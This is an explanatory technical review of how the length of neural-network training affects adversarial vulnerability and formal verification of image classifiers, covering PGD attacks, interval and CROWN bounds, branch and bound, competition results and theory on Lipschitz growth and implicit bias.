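# How training length affects the adversarial vulnerability and verifiability of neural networks

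## How test points are attacked, certified or left undecided

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives a wrong label, or the right label with little confidence. A trained network can be very accurate on new images and still mislabel one of them after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

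Whether an image has an adversarial example nearby depends on the network's weights, which change throughout training. A network saved early may therefore be easier or harder to attack or verify than the same network saved late. Verifying means proving that no adversarial example exists near a given image. Most of the direct evidence on training length concerns attacks on image classifiers. There is little evidence from certifying networks at successive stages of an ordinary training run, so claims about verifiability rely more on indirect argument.

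### Classifiers, checkpoints and the ε-ball

A typical network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector z from the previous layer, computes the affine map Wz + b (W is a matrix of weights, b a vector of offsets), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), replacing negative numbers with zero. Each entry and its ReLU form a neuron, which is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is one affine function of its input.

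The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct.

The perturbation limit ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. Common limits are 2/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The ε-ball around an image x is the set of all images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. This set is called an ℓ∞ ball, although its shape is a cube. Every correctly classified point is either robust at ε, if the margin stays positive everywhere in its ball, or vulnerable, if the margin reaches zero or below somewhere in it. Finding out which is difficult because it means minimising the margin over a ball with thousands of dimensions.

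An epoch is one full pass of training over the training data, and a checkpoint is the network's weights saved at a given point in training. An early-stopped model is the checkpoint with the best result on some held-out measure, such as the loss on test data. A lightly trained model is one that has had few epochs, whether or not it did best on any held-out measure. If the test loss in a run is lowest at epoch 90, the early-stopped model has had 90 epochs of training, while the checkpoint from epoch 3 is lightly trained and probably not very accurate. A long-trained model is one trained well past the point where its training error was near zero.

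Both the training objective and the number of epochs matter. Ordinary training minimises the loss on unperturbed data only. Adversarial training minimises the loss on perturbed inputs found by an attack. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss over perturbations within ε.

### Attacks, and what their failure is worth

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. It runs the logic of training backwards. The weights stay fixed, and the attack changes the image so as to raise the loss:

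1. Start from a random point in the ε-ball around the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
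5. Repeat until the label changes or the steps run out, then restart from another random point.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))), where θ is the weights, y is the correct label, L is the loss and Π is the projection.

A successful PGD attack proves that a test point is vulnerable, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the wrong label. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the point is robust. An attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts visits about 2,000 points in a ball that contains vastly more, and it reaches only points that the gradient leads to. Mądry and colleagues still had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded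 that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show one such point, a handwritten eight that survives PGD with that same budget of 200 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.1, although exhaustive search finds a perturbation within the same limit that the network labels a two. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often PGD misses such points by comparing it with an exact method. On one network for MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) at ε = 0.3, the error under attack was 19.70% with PGD and at least 24.12% with the exact method. Both figures include the 11.16% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Among the remaining images, PGD found only about two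 thirds of the vulnerable points that the exact method found. PGD missed points more often at larger ε, and most of those it missed had their nearest adversarial example close to the limit.

Gradients can also mislead an attack throughout a test set. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. With attacks designed to get round this, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation that still fails on some images. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that show none of these signs but whose robustness is still overestimated, because one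 term of the attack's loss dominates and pulls the search in a poor direction.

This affects comparisons between checkpoints. If the gradients become less useful to the attack as training goes on, the attack will succeed less often against later checkpoints even if they are no safer than earlier ones.

### Certificates from interval bounds

To certify a point, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ε-ball. If the bound is positive, the ball contains no adversarial examples. Most methods use bound propagation, which computes this bound by passing bounds on the input through the network one layer at a time.

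The cheapest version is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which keeps one interval per neuron. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre c and radius r, so that each input zⱼ lies between cⱼ − rⱼ and cⱼ + rⱼ. After the affine map, the outputs lie in a box with

- centre Wc + b
- radius |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

The absolute values are needed because each input can raise or lower the output by at most its radius times the size of its weight, and in the worst case all the inputs shift the output in the same direction. For a neuron with weights 2 and −1, no offset, and two inputs each between 0.4 and 0.6, the centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Since ReLU never decreases, it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

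At the last layer, the verifier checks whether the lower bound on the correct class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other logit. Gowal and colleagues get slightly tighter bounds by folding the subtraction of the logits into the last weight matrix and bounding the difference directly. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

IBP ignores the relations between neurons. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons both compute max(0, x + 1), an output equal to the first minus the second is always zero. IBP bounds each neuron between 0 and 2, so it bounds the output between −2 and 2. In a deep network, each later layer multiplies this extra width by the absolute values of its weights, so the final bound can be too loose to certify a point even when the true margin is large.

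### Tighter bounds with CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps much of this information. For each neuron, CROWN uses one straight line above the ReLU and one below it instead of an interval.

If a neuron's input bounds l and u are both positive, the neuron is on throughout the ball and its output equals its input. If both are negative, its output is zero. The upper and lower lines are exact in both cases, but not for unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, which may be on or off. For these, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and has the formula u(y − l)/(u − l), where y is the neuron's input. The lower line is ay for some slope a between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues choose a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the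 area between the lower line and the ReLU. With l = −1 and u = 3, the lower line is y and the upper line is ¾(y + 1). At y = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.75.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each output with its lower line where the coefficient is positive and with its upper line where the coefficient is negative. The result is linear in that layer's inputs, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before, so CROWN repeats the step until it reaches the input. The margin is then at least a·x′ + d, where d is a constant and a is a vector with one coefficient per pixel (not the slope above). The smallest value of that expression in the ε-ball around x is a·x + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), which can be computed without a search. In the example with two identical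 neurons, the coefficients cancel and the bound is exactly zero.

All the looseness in CROWN comes from unstable neurons. If the bounds leave no unstable neurons, the network is affine inside the ball and the answer is exact, but in practice there are usually many. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best distance the fast bounding methods of the time could guarantee was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. A later refinement, α-CROWN, tightens the bound for each case by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines with gradient ascent.

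### Branch and bound

IBP and CROWN are incomplete because a negative lower bound on the margin can mean either that the point is vulnerable or that the bound is loose. Branch and bound determines which is true, given enough time. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so its lines are exact and the bounds tighten. A case with a positive margin bound needs no more splitting, and the verifier splits any other case on another unstable neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, nothing remains to approximate, so the method always reaches an answer.

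Branch and bound can take a long time to finish, since k unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵏ cases and the underlying problem is NP-complete. It is practical only because many cases can be settled without further splitting. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made it much faster by including the split conditions in CROWN's backward pass. Plain bound propagation cannot use the fact that one neuron is on when it bounds another, so it wastes time on cases that cannot occur. The new method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. If time runs out, the lowest bound over the cases still open is still useful, because it is valid, though loose.

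Training strongly affects how long verification takes. Tjeng and colleagues, whose exact method uses a mixed-integer programming solver for the on-or-off choices, timed two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, both at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. The network from certified training had on average 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the one from adversarial training had 546 and took 136 seconds. Network size is therefore a poor guide to verification difficulty, which can also differ greatly between two checkpoints of the same training run.

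### Counting the whole test set

Evaluators usually run the attack first, because it takes little computation and a success settles the point. They then try to certify the surviving points with fast bounds, and send any that remain undecided to branch and bound, with a time limit for each point. Tjeng and colleagues save computation in a similar way inside their verifier, by computing interval bounds for every neuron and refining only those that include both positive and negative values. Without this selective refinement, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds.

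Every test point then falls into exactly one of four groups:

misclassified + attacked + certified + undecided = 100% of the test set

A misclassified point is wrong before anyone perturbs it. An attacked point is one that the network gets right but for which some search, PGD or branch and bound, has found an adversarial example within ε. The undecided points are those that the network gets right and that neither side settled within the budget. (Dividing by the correctly classified points only, as some papers do, gives different percentages.)

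*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes enough data to calculate how many test images were misclassified, attacked, certified or left undecided for six image classifiers. All six came from certified training, and the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are sets of small colour photographs. The misclassified and attacked columns are calculated by subtraction.

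| Dataset and ε | Network | Misclassified | Attacked | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 16.46% | 10.92% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 14.63% | 10.76% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 42.81% | 20.36% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 42.26% | 21.82% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 58.79% | 11.04% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
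| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 58.11% | 9.53% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These results don't show which of the two CIFAR-10 networks, standard or wide, is more robust at 2/255. The standard network's certified fraction is almost six points higher, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images, and any of those might be robust. The truly robust share is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

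The certified fraction is a lower bound on true robustness, and the attacked fraction is a lower bound on true vulnerability. Both can rise at once. For example, in a run where 10% of test points stay misclassified throughout, an early checkpoint might have 40% attacked, 10% certified and 40% undecided, and a later one 55% attacked, 20% certified and 15% undecided. Attacks alone would suggest that training had made the network more vulnerable, and a verifier alone would suggest the opposite. The true vulnerable share was between 40% and 80% at the early checkpoint and between 55% and 70% at the later one, so it could have risen or fallen.

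Published figures often don't show how many points were left undecided. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a looser method and counted anything still unresolved as attackable. This is cautious for a safety claim, and they say it may overstate the error. It also means that this "verified error" could differ between two checkpoints only because the solver needs more time on one of them.

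### What current tools manage

Verification has become faster and now works on some much larger networks. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues wrote that an exact solver might need several hours for one input to a network with 300 neurons. In the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 problems on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, with a limit of about two minutes each. It also proved all 18 properties for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change.

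Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%) of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers wrote with an AI coding tool over two months, settled 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses only methods that need little compute. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the problem. These methods alone settled 1,551 problems (46%), with 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs.

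SuperSimple's quick PGD attack found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but its quick bounds gave only 27% as many proofs. The 85% overstates PGD's performance, since 662 of the counterexamples came from one set of tiny text classifiers on which it missed none that the winner found. On the other benchmarks it found 345 and the winner found 520. In a benchmark with some deliberately hidden counterexamples, the winner found 45 and SuperSimple found none. The 27% understates how well the bounds work, because the creators of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks left out images that CROWN proves easily, and SuperSimple has results on only 17 of the track's 24 benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers it settled 149 of 150 problems. These percentages don't carry over to an ordinary test set, because the organisers want problems that separate good tools from better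 ones.

One benchmark includes networks that have been rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The rewriting leaves the robustness of every point unchanged but makes proofs harder to find. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, the winner proved 96 properties and SuperSimple proved 28. The certified fraction therefore depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute, and training changes both.

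The proofs are also not quite absolute. Verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so when a point's worst margin is very close to zero, its sign can depend on the software that runs the network. The 2026 organisers accepted a counterexample as a refutation of another tool's proof only if it met the specification exactly in a fixed reference environment. Tools also have bugs, and even the winner gave one wrong answer. These problems matter for a few borderline points but hardly affect differences of several percentage points between checkpoints.

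### Four views on training length

There are four views on how these fractions change during training. The first is that longer ordinary training makes networks easier to attack. The second is that robustness appears late, with accuracy under attack rising long after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off. The third is that whether more epochs increase or reduce robustness depends on the training objective and the data. The fourth is that lightly trained networks can be certified by bound propagation alone, without branch and bound.

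## The view that longer ordinary training makes networks easier to attack

The argument for this view is that an image's safety depends on the size of its margin and how quickly a perturbation can reduce it. Long training tends to increase both. If the rate of reduction grows faster than the margin, the nearest adversarial example moves closer to the image, even as the network becomes more accurate and more confident.

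### Margin divided by gradient

Let m(x) be the margin at image x and ∇m(x) its gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel. For a small perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε does the most damage by moving every pixel by exactly ε against the sign of its gradient. This lowers the margin by ε‖∇m(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The margin therefore reaches zero at a perturbation of about

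ε* ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁

Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 100 at an early checkpoint. The smallest change that makes the network misclassify it is about 0.02, or 5/255. If further training raises the margin to 6 and the gradient norm to 600, that change shrinks to about 0.01. The image is robust to changes of up to 4/255 at the early checkpoint but vulnerable to them at the later one, although its margin has tripled.

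The estimate is exact if no neuron switches on or off along the way and the runner-up class stays the same. Otherwise the gradient can change inside the ball. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko that uses the largest gradient anywhere in the ball, which gives a guaranteed minimum distance instead of an estimate.

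Large gradients alone don't make a network vulnerable. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies every margin and every margin gradient by ten, but the network still gives every input the same label. Evidence for the view has to show that, as training continues, either gradients grow faster than margins or attacks succeed more often.

For small perturbations, the estimate works well in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used several methods to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network by changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one brightness step. The share of images whose predicted label changed depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm of the loss, regardless of the training method. Other attacks had different success rates but showed the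 same close relation to the gradient norm.

### Training past the lowest test loss

The same paper, which is mainly about image size, has the most direct evidence that ordinary training can continue past the point that is best for robustness. In a newly initialised network with d input values, each entry of the gradient is about 1/√d in size, so the gradient norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, is about √d. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and should multiply the norm by about eight.

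To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, which adds no information. They trained one network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength, including no adversarial training. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. They attacked the networks using PGD, limited to 0.08% of the pixel range. After training, gradient norms on test images and vulnerability both still grew with √d, while accuracy hardly depended on image size.

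They also tracked the networks for 256-pixel images throughout training, using cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In networks with little or no adversarial training, the test loss was lowest around epoch 40 to 50 and then rose steeply, while the test error kept falling. This can happen because a few very confident mistakes add a lot to the loss but count only once each in the error. The error rate under attack followed the loss and also rose.

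Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then compared the 20 epochs with the lowest test loss with the last 20 epochs of training. The later checkpoints could be more accurate, but they were considerably more vulnerable. Early stopping therefore acted as a defence. (The paper's introduction puts the turning point at the lowest *training* loss, but the comparison uses the test loss, and the training loss fell steadily to the end.)

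After about epoch 50, the average gradient norm of the loss fell on the training images and rose on the test images. This suggests that longer training may make networks easier to attack because the loss becomes flat around the points the network has fitted but stays steep elsewhere.

These norms describe the loss, not the margin. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by the probability the network assigns to it, so it is close to zero where the network is confidently right, however steep the margin, and large where the network is confidently wrong. Growing confidence could therefore explain part of both trends, but it can't explain the rise in successful attacks, because rescaling the logits changes the network's confidence without changing its predicted labels.

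The attack results are strong evidence for a narrow claim. The limit of 0.08% is about a fifth of one brightness step and about 40 times smaller than the common limit of 8/255. At such a small scale, the first-order estimate is most accurate and PGD probably misses few vulnerable points. At 8/255, many neurons can switch inside the ball, and two checkpoints could rank differently. Enlarging the images also makes every network more vulnerable than it would be at the original size. The results compare a well-trained network with one trained even longer, so they don't show that a lightly trained network would be safer than either.

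### One, ten and thirty epochs on MNIST

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, trained a network on MNIST for 1, 10 and 30 epochs, which they described as underfitting, the software's default and overfitting. They attacked each version with a targeted method, which tries to make the network classify an image of one digit as a particular other digit. The attack sets the pixels that most favour the target to full brightness, and it fails if changing 15% of the pixels (about 118 of 784) does not produce the target classification.

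Which digits were easiest to attack changed with training:

| Epochs | Easiest digits to attack | Easiest digits to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 and 9 | 2, 3 and 8 |
| 30 | 1 and 6 | 2, 4 and 5 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the effect of an attack is inconsistent across training lengths, and they don't claim that vulnerability rises overall. At 10 epochs, the attack turned 97% of ones into eights but only 0.1% into zeros, and 94% of nines into sevens but only 21% of sevens into nines. An experimenter who tested a single pair of digits could therefore find that training raised or lowered vulnerability, depending on the pair. The attack limits the number of changed pixels but not the size of each change, so its success rates are weak evidence about robustness within the ε-balls that verifiers use.

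### Sensitivity over tens of thousands of epochs

Other evidence comes from measuring sensitivity directly, using a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change across all pairs of inputs. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the greatest local sensitivity at any training point. The upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input.

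They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset whose inputs have only 40 values, for up to 83,000 epochs. In a network with 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold from its initial value and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. One run of the narrower network gave these values:

| Epoch | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
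|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 |
| 1,000 | 1.336 |
| 2,000 | 3.762 |
| 5,000 | 7.974 |
| 10,000 | 9.928 |
| 50,000 | 19.390 |

Most of the relative growth came early, but from epoch 2,500 on, the lower bound still rose roughly as the number of epochs to the power 0.46, so doubling the training length raised it by about 38%. Khromov and Singh found a similar exponent, 0.49, over the last 30 of 90 epochs for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on the large photograph dataset ImageNet.

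The lower bound seems to be close to the true value over realistic inputs. On MNIST1D, adding test points and a million mixtures of data points raised the lower bound only modestly. In a two-dimensional example small enough to sample densely, the lower bound was 135.8, the estimate from dense sampling was 144.2 and the upper bound was 389.1. The upper bound is much looser in deep networks, and for ResNet50 it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound.

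Khromov and Singh also derived an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows in proportion to the number of training steps, assuming a constant learning rate (the size of each weight update relative to the gradient) and a cap on the gradients. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) modelled training as a random process in continuous time and derived how an upper bound on the constant changes, including that it grows without limit near convergence.

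This work establishes that ordinary training makes networks more sensitive, but how easy they are to attack also depends on the margin, which neither bound includes. Margins should grow too, because larger margins keep reducing the cross-entropy loss after every training image is correct. If they grew 63-fold along with the sensitivity, the distance to a wrong answer would stay about the same, and if they grew faster, it would increase, as it would have to for delayed robustness to occur. A Lipschitz constant also describes the network where it is steepest, and most test points may lie elsewhere. Settling the question would require recording the margin and its gradient for the same test points at each checkpoint.

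### A bound that can double at every epoch

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, offer a theorem that connects training length to robustness. Their main subject is graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked items, but one version covers ordinary layered networks. It bounds the adversarial risk, meaning the average over inputs of the largest change in output that a perturbation of size ε can cause. For a network with k layers after t epochs, the risk is at most

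γ = ε × the product over layers i = 1, …, k of (2ᵗ‖W₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*⁽ⁱ⁾‖)

Here W₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the initial weight matrix of layer i, W\*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the local optimum that training approaches, and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. The proof has four steps:

1. A layer with weights W, followed by a ReLU or similar function, stretches the difference between two inputs by at most ‖W‖. The whole network therefore stretches it by at most the product of these norms.
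2. The proof assumes that the loss is L-smooth, which means that its gradient can't change faster than L times the change in the weights. Since the gradient is zero at W\*, its size at W is at most L‖W − W\*‖.
3. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore takes the norm of the weights from ‖W‖ to at most (1 + ηL)‖W‖ + ηL‖W\*‖.
4. The proof also assumes that η is at most 1/L, so 1 + ηL is at most 2. Repeating the step t times gives the factor 2ᵗ.

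The theorem doesn't support Ennadir and colleagues' conclusion that more epochs make a network more vulnerable. It shows only that an upper limit on vulnerability rises with more epochs, and vulnerability itself could still rise, fall or stay the same. If a two-layer network stops changing at epoch 50, for example, it is just as robust at epoch 100, but the limit has grown by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

The bound is also far too large to constrain anything. With two layers and t = 100, the factor is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The graph networks in the paper's experiments had two graph layers and trained for 300 epochs, so the factor is 2⁶⁰⁰. For attacks that add or remove links, the product of the layers enters the bound twice, so the largest term has a factor of 2¹²⁰⁰.

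Ennadir and colleagues note that (1 + ηL)ᵗ can replace 2ᵗ, and that for small η this is about 1 + tηL, which grows only linearly. The approximation holds only while tηL is well below 1. At their learning rate of 0.01, if L were 1, the factor per layer would be 1.105 after 10 epochs and about 20 after 300, while the linear approximation gives 1.1 and 4. If L were 10, the factor after 300 epochs would be about 2.6 trillion. The sharper form can therefore give sensible numbers for short runs with small learning rates, but it is only an upper limit.

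Most of the looseness comes from step 3. As training converges, W approaches W\* and the updates shrink, but the proof replaces ‖W − W\*‖ with ‖W‖ + ‖W\*‖, which doesn't shrink. The paper also gives a version of the bound that accounts for this shrinking, under the extra assumption that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum degree of curvature everywhere). In that version, the initial weights' contribution fades with each epoch and the bound falls towards a fixed value. Whether the bound rises or falls with training therefore depends on the assumptions. This doesn't show that long training is safe, because the losses of real networks are not strongly convex. The assumption of a finite optimum is also doubtful, since Khromov and Singh point out that cross-entropy converges only as the weights grow without limit.

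### Accuracy under attack on citation graphs

The experiments in the same paper are better evidence than the theorem. Ennadir and colleagues used two datasets, Cora (2,708 scientific papers) and CiteSeer (3,327). In both, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. After every epoch, they measured a graph network's test accuracy with and without an attack on the links. The attacks changed between 10% and 40% of the links across their experiments.

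Accuracy without an attack rose and then levelled off. Accuracy under attack also rose at first, but then declined while ordinary accuracy was near its plateau. The early rise is expected, because an untrained network gets most nodes wrong even without an attack. The later decline supports the view and agrees with the CIFAR-10 result, where the damage also came after the network had done most of its learning.

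Ennadir and colleagues also report the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, which they call the success rate. This gap is weaker evidence than the decline, since it can widen just because the network classifies more nodes correctly, which gives the attacker more correct classifications to change.

It is unclear how far the result applies to images, because changing a tenth of Cora's links, or about 520 of them, has no natural equivalent in pixels. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that training length may not be the largest influence on vulnerability. On MNIST, networks with different schemes for choosing the initial weights had similar ordinary accuracy, but at ε = 0.1 accuracy under attack was about 60 percentage points higher with the best scheme than with the worst.

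### Where gradient descent ends up

Researchers have also studied theoretically which weights training approaches if it continues forever. When a network can fit all its training data, many settings of the weights do so, and gradient descent favours some of them, a tendency called its implicit bias. With cross-entropy and similar losses, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles towards one that makes the smallest training margin large relative to the size of the weights.

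Longer training makes a linear classifier more robust. Soudry and colleagues showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that gradient descent slowly approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights. This ratio is the straight-line distance from the nearest training point to the boundary between the classes, so very long training moves the boundary away from the training points.

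With a hidden layer the ratio no longer measures a distance between inputs, and the same preference can do harm. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this for one setting in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). They assume

- a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes
- gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps
- training that has already classified every training point correctly and then continues without end
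- training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another, which requires many more dimensions than examples.

Suppose there are n training inputs of length √d, with both classes well represented. A perturbation of length about √(d/n) is then enough to change the label the trained network gives a training point. Another network of the same kind fits the same data and withstands perturbations of length about √d, but training doesn't find it.

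Real images are far from being at right angles to one another. In 2023, Frei, Vardi and colleagues relaxed this condition by extending the result to clustered data with only small correlations between the clusters. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal studied the same kind of data but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, and gradient flow then led to a robust network. The harm therefore depends on the activation function as well as the length of training.

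Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem compares the endpoint of training with a network that training never reaches. Showing that longer training makes networks easier to attack would require comparing the endpoint with an earlier checkpoint of the same run, which could be just as fragile.

### Are robust features learned first?

A popular explanation for why long training might do harm is that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. A feature is a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs every image, within the limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. The outline of an animal might be robust, while a faint texture that differs between the two classes might be useful but not robust.

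If networks did learn in this order, stopping training early would leave a network that relies mostly on robust features. Three research groups proposed the idea in 2021 to explain why surrogates from partway through training produce adversarial examples that transfer better than those made with surrogates from the end of training. An adversarial example transfers when it is made for one network (the surrogate) and also fools another (the target).

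Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested the explanation on altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and others in which only non-robust features are useful. They trained surrogates on the mostly robust version and on a non-robust one, then attacked ten ordinary networks with adversarial examples made from the surrogates at each epoch. Transfer from both surrogates peaked between about epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. Under the explanation, transfer should have fallen over time for the robust surrogate and risen for the non-robust one. In a second experiment, they trained the surrogate on ordinary CIFAR-10 and the targets on the altered versions. Examples from the same surrogate epoch transferred best to all four targets, whether the targets' features were robust or not.

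The apparent effect of training length was largely an effect of the learning rate. In the standard training schedule, the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epoch 50 and again at epoch 100, and transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When Gubri and colleagues moved the drop to another epoch, the peak moved with it. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

These experiments are only indirect evidence against the claim that robust features come first, because they use transfer as a stand-in for how similar two networks' features are. They also don't measure how vulnerable the surrogate is. A network can be easy to attack through quirks that no other network shares, and its adversarial examples then transfer badly. Conversely, Gubri and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training with tiny perturbations, which filters out some non-robust features,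 made networks better surrogates. The decline in transfer late in training is therefore not evidence that the network has become easier or harder to attack.

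## The view that robustness appears late in very long training

When ordinary training continues far longer than it did in most of the experiments above, some networks become harder to attack well after they have stopped improving on ordinary test data. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, call this delayed robustness. The idea comes from delayed generalisation, or grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. Their small networks quickly learned to do modular arithmetic on the training examples but began to get test examples right only much later. Humayun and colleagues asked whether a network with no such late jump in accuracy on ordinary test data might still have one on adversarial examples.

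An earlier paper by Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, also reported that robustness improved late in training. They trained image classifiers well past zero training error and used the DeepFool attack on 100 test images per network to measure how large a perturbation it needed. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, their robustness measure improved by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across datasets and networks. Since the mean is about ten times the median, a few combinations of dataset and network must account for most of the gain.

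Papyan and colleagues reported this late robustness alongside neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's outputs for all images of a class converge towards a single point. Collapse is probably not the cause, because *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) finds severe collapse with standard adversarial training but none with TRADES, a related method that also trains robust networks.

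### How a ReLU network divides its input space

Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the geometry of ReLU networks. A neuron in the first layer, with weights w and offset b, switches between on and off where w · x + b = 0. This border is a line if the input has two values, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. The borders of all the neurons divide the input space into pieces called linear regions. No neuron switches inside a region ω, so the network is affine there, with f(x) = A_ω x + b_ω.

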